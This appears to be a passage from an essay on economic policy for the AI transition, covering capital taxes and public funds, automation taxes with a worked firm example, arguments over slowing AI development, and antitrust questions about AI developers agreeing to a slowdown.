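Societies can share the gains from AI without predicting how companies will use it. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab press release, Agrawal says AI could raise living standards widely or concentrate wealth, depending on how societies redesign their political and economic systems. He wants them to start redesigning before the full transformation arrives. They could tax capital more, pay people an income, or buy shares in AI companies through a public fund.

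In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, owners of capital receive about 55 percent of GDP, and transfers to cognitive workers come to 9 percent of GDP. An extra tax of about 16 percent on capital owners' income would cover the transfers if it didn't reduce investment. The United States could probably afford this, but many other countries couldn't. If an American AI system replaces call-center workers in India, India may be unable to tax most of the profit.

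A tax on automation itself would instead aim to stop firms from automating too much. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, discusses a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which firms do this even though they know it will hurt them. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $20,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs that firm and nine similar ones $3,000 each. The firm that automates gains $17,000, while the ten firms together lose $10,000. A tax of $27,000, equal to the cost to the other nine, would stop the firm from automating.

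This argument assumes that nobody else spends the money the firm saves. If its owners spend it, or invest it in data centers, the demand doesn't disappear. Companies already put close to $1 trillion a year into AI, so too little spending isn't an obvious problem today. A tax on automation could still make sense as a way to slow job losses while people retrain, but that reason would suggest a different rate.

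### Slowing down and antitrust

Economists have no common position on slowing AI development. Roger Myerson, who won a Nobel prize for his work on designing economic rules, argues for "deliberate caution," especially in the countries that adopt AI first. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) also worries that AI could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions, and considers how to raise safety standards without formal regulation.

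According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Acemoglu and Lensman found that society may do best to adopt a transformative technology gradually if its harms are uncertain and firms don't bear all of them. Their model concerns how fast firms use a technology, and a slower rollout to customers wouldn't by itself stop a takeoff inside a laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, by contrast, put the burden of proof on people who want to slow down, and Cochrane opposes acting before the harms are known.

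If AI developers agreed to slow down, they might break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June, soon after Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause. In September, Gold (2026) reported that senators had sought to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill. Scripps News (2026) covered a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers.

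According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging." The term means building barriers that keep competitors out. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

The race example supports both sides. An agreement to be careful would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 1 percent and raise each developer's expected gain by $8 billion, so developers would want it even if they cared nothing about safety. But once they were allowed to discuss how fast to release products, they could also use the talks to keep prices high or shut out a new competitor.

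In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts, without naming them or indicating how many were economists. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Several suggested that the Justice Department review proposed agreements in advance, which it can already do. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that hurt competition. Another cited a Supreme Court ruling, in a case involving a society of engineers, that arguably prevents regulators from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

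If that reading is right, guidance can't protect an agreement whose main purpose is to slow competition. One of the experts preferred regulation in advance. In the race example, a law requiring both developers to be careful would reduce risk as much as a private agreement, without the developers having to negotiate. The law would also bind a third developer that had refused to join the agreement.
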